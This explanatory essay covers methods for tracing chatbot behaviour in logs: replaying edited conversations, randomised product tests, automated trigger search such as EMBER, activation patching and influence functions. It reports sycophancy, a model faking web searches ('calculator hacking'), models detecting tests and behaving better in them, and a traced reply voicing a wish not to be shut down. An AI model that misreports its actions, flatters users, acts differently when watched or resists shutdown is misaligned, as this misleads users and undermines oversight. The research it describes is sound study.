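The effect was also smaller in the other direction. When the researchers turned requests for an answer into questions about a proposed move, the share of GPT-5.5's replies that named the best move fell from 94 to 74 percent. This test used different messages from different conversations, and the coach may have been continuing a pattern of giving answers. To learn how much a feature matters, researchers should remove it from conversations that have it and add it to conversations that don't.

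The researchers had first used language models to play the participants. Simulated players who asked for the answer usually got it, as people did. But the coach was less likely to name the best move when people thought aloud, and more likely to when simulated players did. This difference is a good reason to replay what real people wrote where logs exist.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot in a log claims to have feelings after 30 percent of affectionate messages and 10 percent of other messages. All the numbers in this example are invented. The affectionate messages typically contain a sentence such as "You mean so much to me" along with a question or some news.

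Researchers pick 200 affectionate messages, each from a different conversation, and delete only the affectionate sentence. The model writes 20 replies to each version.

| Input | Replies that claim feelings |
|---|---|
| Affectionate messages, replayed unchanged | 30% (1,200 of 4,000) |
| Same messages without the affectionate sentence | 24% (960 of 4,000) |
| Other messages in the log | 10% |

The unchanged replay gives 30 percent, as the log did, so the researchers have probably got the model and its hidden instructions roughly right. If it had given 18 percent, they would have needed to find out why before interpreting any other results.

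Deleting the sentence lowers the rate by 6 points, so it accounts for 6 of the 20 points separating affectionate messages from others. The other 14 come from the earlier conversation, the kind of user who writes such messages, or the rest of the message. The sentence is a trigger in these conversations, but someone using only the log would have overestimated its effect more than threefold.

Blind labelling matters here because a reply such as "That makes me happy" reads differently after a declaration of love than after a question about train times. Where possible, raters should see the reply without the message. Otherwise, they should see the same neutral description of the message for both versions.

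Treating all 8,000 replies as independent makes the result look more certain than it is, because replies within a conversation share the same history and user and so resemble each other. That method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.1 to 7.9 points. If the 200 differences, one per conversation, have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 25/√200, or about 1.8 points, and the interval is about 2.5 to 9.5. Adding conversations would narrow this interval much more than generating more replies per conversation, which would have little effect. If some users contributed several conversations, the researchers should average by user instead.

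An average effect of 6 points can also hide large differences between conversations. The sentence might add 6 points in every conversation, or 60 points in a tenth of them and nothing in the rest. In the second case, the researchers should look for what the affected conversations have in common.

### What the earlier conversation contributes

The researchers in the example could split the 14 unexplained points further by editing the history. If they replaced the chatbot's earlier declarations of affection with neutral text and the rate fell from 24 to 14 percent, those declarations would account for 10 of the 14 points.

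In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) made edits like this to real conversations from WildChat and another public collection, ShareLM. They replaced all the chatbot's earlier replies with a placeholder or one-sentence summaries, then had four models answer the user's next message. Answers based on the summaries were often at least as good as those based on the full history.

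The model sometimes carried over mistakes from its earlier replies. In one conversation, a user received code for one method of analysing data, then asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from the old reply that didn't belong in the new code, which introduced a bug. When it couldn't see the old reply, it wrote correct code. Huang, Choshen and colleagues report that hallucinations spread in the same way, so the cause of a false statement in a log may be several turns earlier.

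Deleting earlier replies also shortens the input, which could itself affect a model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using simulated users who gave a task's instructions a little at a time. Replacing each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" improved the final answer by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 with the word repeated to match the original reply's length. Shorter input therefore doesn't explain the improvement, at least in that set.

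Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one earlier reply at a time. On tasks marked simply right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48 percent of the conversations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation. If any edit had a 10 percent chance of producing a right answer, six tries would succeed at least once in 47 percent of conversations. The study ran the models at temperature 0, which reduces chance variation, but even a meaningless edit can lead to a different answer. Making irrelevant edits to the same conversations would show how much of the 48 percent depends on what the replaced replies said.

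A user's history can matter over much longer periods. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without those chat histories. A short profile of the user, like the stored memory in commercial chatbots, increased excessive agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4. In GPT-5.1, neither the profiles nor the full histories made a significant difference.

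Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user, and 25 percent more agreeable after the user's own conversations. Comparing a real history only with an empty one would therefore have overstated how much of the effect comes from knowing the user. The memory profiles are a bigger problem for anyone studying logs, because most logs leave out stored memory. A replay without it could miss a large part of what shaped the original reply.

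### Later reactions and retired models

A replay test shows how the model's next reply would have changed, but not how the user would have responded. For example, the new reply might say "I'm a program and don't have feelings", while the user's next logged message is "I love you too", which was written in answer to the original reply. After the new reply, the user might have argued, apologised or closed the window, and the log can't show which.

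Researchers can stop after one reply, which avoids the problem but misses any effect that builds up over several replies. They can also keep the logged messages, but this makes the conversation artificial. Li and colleagues kept the logged messages, and state that their results don't include any effect that works through changes in the user's behaviour.

A third option is to have a language model continue the conversation as the user. In a second experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first concerning reply with a safer one and let the simulated user carry on. Five turns later, the chatbot's replies were still about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale. The judge model's input included the preceding conversation, with the safer reply, which may have led it to rate later replies as less concerning. We don't know whether real users would have calmed down in the same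 way.

Retired models are a more basic obstacle, because outsiders can't run a commercial model once its developer withdraws it, however complete their logs are. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, was available for only a few days. Researchers can test whether the same messages affect a newer model, but this doesn't test why the old one replied as it did. Models with public weights don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy. Researchers would need to test a closed model before it is withdrawn, unless the developer keeps it available to them.

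### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI already replays real conversations on a large scale, though mainly to predict how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, and cuts off each conversation after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for about 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real replies to see whether the forecast was right.

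The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Forecast and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some behaviours are thousands of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast would correlate well. A tougher test is to compare the replay with the assumption that the new model will behave like the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the replay beat this assumption for only 11 of 20 behaviours and was no better overall. It was more useful for behaviours that changed a lot. In 13 cases, a behaviour's rate changed by at least half and OpenAI also had a set of difficult test prompts for it. The replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

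The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as how tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked. If the developer can get these details wrong, outside researchers who don't know the system prompt or the tools should expect larger errors.

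Replaying real conversations has an advantage over using specially written tests, which models can often recognise. When asked to tell tests from real use, a GPT-5.2 detector classed about 5 percent of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests. Replay is therefore less likely to give misleading results when a model behaves better in tests it recognises.

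OpenAI considers targeted tests with difficult prompts better for finding severe but rare dangers, since even a million ordinary conversations may not contain an example.

Outsiders can run a version of this test on WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with rates in ChatGPT. Their list of behaviours covers both human-like replies ("Claiming real-world experiences") and hallucinations ("Fabricated facts"). The correlation was 0.65, and 95 percent of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. This accuracy is enough to distinguish common behaviours from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a rate has doubled.

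Sheahan and Carroll group fabricated facts with five other behaviours that they associate with tool use and longer tasks. Prediction errors for that group were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. Claims of real-world experience are among the other behaviours, so outside researchers can probably use WildChat to estimate human-like claims more reliably than fabricated facts. However, the published averages don't show how accurate the predictions were for either behaviour separately.

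These evaluations change the model and keep the user's message the same, so they measure the effect of a new model version, not of a trigger. OpenAI could use the same system to find triggers by also editing the messages.

### Model updates and randomised tests

A model update is a kind of natural experiment, because many people suddenly get a different model while their habits stay much the same. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. A sudden rise like this suggests that the update was the cause, but other things can change in the same week. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI also adjusts system prompts between releases.

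A comparison group helps show whether a model update caused a change in the logs. Suppose the share of replies in which the chatbot claims to have feelings rises from 2 to 5 percent among people who get an update, and from 2 to 3 percent among people who stay on the old model. If the two groups would otherwise have changed equally, the update accounts for about 2 points of the 3-point rise in the first group. This assumption is doubtful if people chose whether to switch, since enthusiasts tend to switch first.

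A *randomised product test* removes that doubt by assigning versions to users at random. With enough users, the groups will be alike on average in loneliness, favourite subjects and every other trait, recorded or not. Users also react naturally to each reply, so the test includes the effects that a replay leaves out. Choosing what to measure is difficult because users' approval can hide a problem, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update.

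Randomly assigning users to versions of a chatbot doesn't randomise the conversations they have. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who both get a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist defuses the rudeness and has a fairly civil conversation, while the troll insults the chatbot and the exchange becomes vicious. The experiment shows the effect of being assigned the rude chatbot, but comparing the civil conversations with the vicious ones largely means comparing therapists with trolls, as it would in an ordinary log.

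To measure the effect of one message, researchers have to randomise at that point in the conversation. For example, a company could wait until its chatbot was about to claim a feeling, then randomly send either that reply or a version without the claim. The two groups would have similar users and conversation histories, so any later difference in how long people stayed or what they wrote would come from the claim. Unlike the regression by Moore and colleagues, this experiment could show whether such claims keep people talking. Removing a claim is also easier to justify ethically than adding one, since nobody would receive more of them than they do now.

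### Searching for triggers automatically

All of these tests start with a suspected trigger. Researchers can find some in logs, but logs contain only what people have already typed. Automated search looks for new inputs that produce a chosen behaviour.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, divide the methods into three families. In the simplest, people or language models write test messages from what they already know about chatbots, without trying them on the target model. In the second, a language model either learns from a set of the target's past replies or bases its next message on the target's replies so far. The most adaptive methods involve trying a message, seeing whether it works, and learning from the result.

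Their own system, EMBER, belongs to the last family. One language model plays the user and writes several candidate messages, the target model replies, and a grader gives each attempt 1 if the behaviour appeared and 0 if it didn't. If *r* is an attempt's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for the group, the learning signal is

*A* = (*r* − μ)/σ

Training makes messages with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. The early version tended to repeat the same message every turn, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition. They also had the model choose a general strategy before writing each message, which made it try more varied approaches.

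One task was to make the target model say it had made a mistake when its earlier answers were right. Adaptive methods succeeded in 45 percent of attempts on average, after a few thousand queries to the target. They succeeded in 19 percent of attempts on another task, which tested whether the model used information from earlier in the conversation. Fixed test questions found few failures or none. Models released within a year of one test's publication in February 2024 scored almost perfectly on it, but adaptive search still found failures in them. A good score on an old list of triggers is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has no triggers.

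Search shows that an input can produce a behaviour, but not which part of the input is responsible. A successful message might combine flattery, a false claim and a demand for an apology, so researchers would have to remove each in turn and replay the conversation. The search may also find messages that lead the grader to misjudge the reply, or that no real user would write. Checking the logs for similar messages would show whether the trigger matters in ordinary use.

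### From the trigger to the model and its training

Replay tests deal with triggers. Finding out what the model computed, or what in its training made it respond that way, takes other methods.

If the weights are public and the log contains the full input, researchers can run the logged conversation through the model and record its activations. A probe could then show, for instance, that a direction linked to making things up became active before a false date appeared.

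This would only be a correlation inside the model. To test for a cause, researchers can replay the conversation with and without the trigger, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and see whether the reply changes. If copying activations from the run without the affectionate sentence into the run with it stops the chatbot from claiming to have feelings, those activations probably carry the sentence's effect.

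A direction in a model's activations can also change meaning during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that pushing the activations along one direction made a model more likely to answer "yes" to standalone questions, but more likely to answer "no" after a long conversation about chakras. A probe trained on short questions could therefore give wrong results on a long log, so researchers should check it on conversations like the ones they want to study.

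Tracing a reply to its training text requires access to that text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace searches it for passages that match parts of a reply word for word. If an OLMo model's reply includes "I grew up by the sea," the tool might find the same sentence in a memoir. This would prove that the sentence was in the training data, but not that the memoir caused the reply. The model might have produced the sentence without the memoir, after training on thousands of similar ones. Finding no match proves even less, since a model can combine ideas from many documents without copying any.

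*Influence functions* address the causal question more directly. They estimate how much more or less likely a reply would have become if a given training example had counted slightly more:

influence ≈ **g**_reply · **H**⁻¹**g**_example

Here **g**_reply is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most increase the probability of the reply, and **g**_example is the same for the training example. **H** describes how sharply the model's errors on its training data grow as the parameters move. A large positive result means that learning the example also pushed the model towards the reply.

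Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). One reply they traced expressed a wish not to be shut down. The most influential passages for a small model mainly shared words with the reply, such as "continue existing", while those for the largest model shared themes with it, including survival and AIs with human-like emotions. A search for exact matches would probably have missed the shared themes.

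The result supports the view that human-like replies draw on human writing and fiction. But it is an estimate, because nobody can calculate **H** exactly for a model of that size, and the method is more accurate for small changes to the training data than for removing a whole genre. The conclusive test is to retrain the model without the suspected text and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is usually too expensive for a large model, though researchers can do it with small models or a short stage of post-training.

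OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins shows how much a developer can learn from its own records. The company compared training replies that contained creature words with those that didn't, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the ones with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. During training, goblins also became more common in replies written without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate as in replies written with it. Some of these replies then probably became examples for later training, which would have reinforced the habit. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If goblins become rare in later models, that will support the explanation, but it won't show how much each change contributed, because OpenAI made both together.
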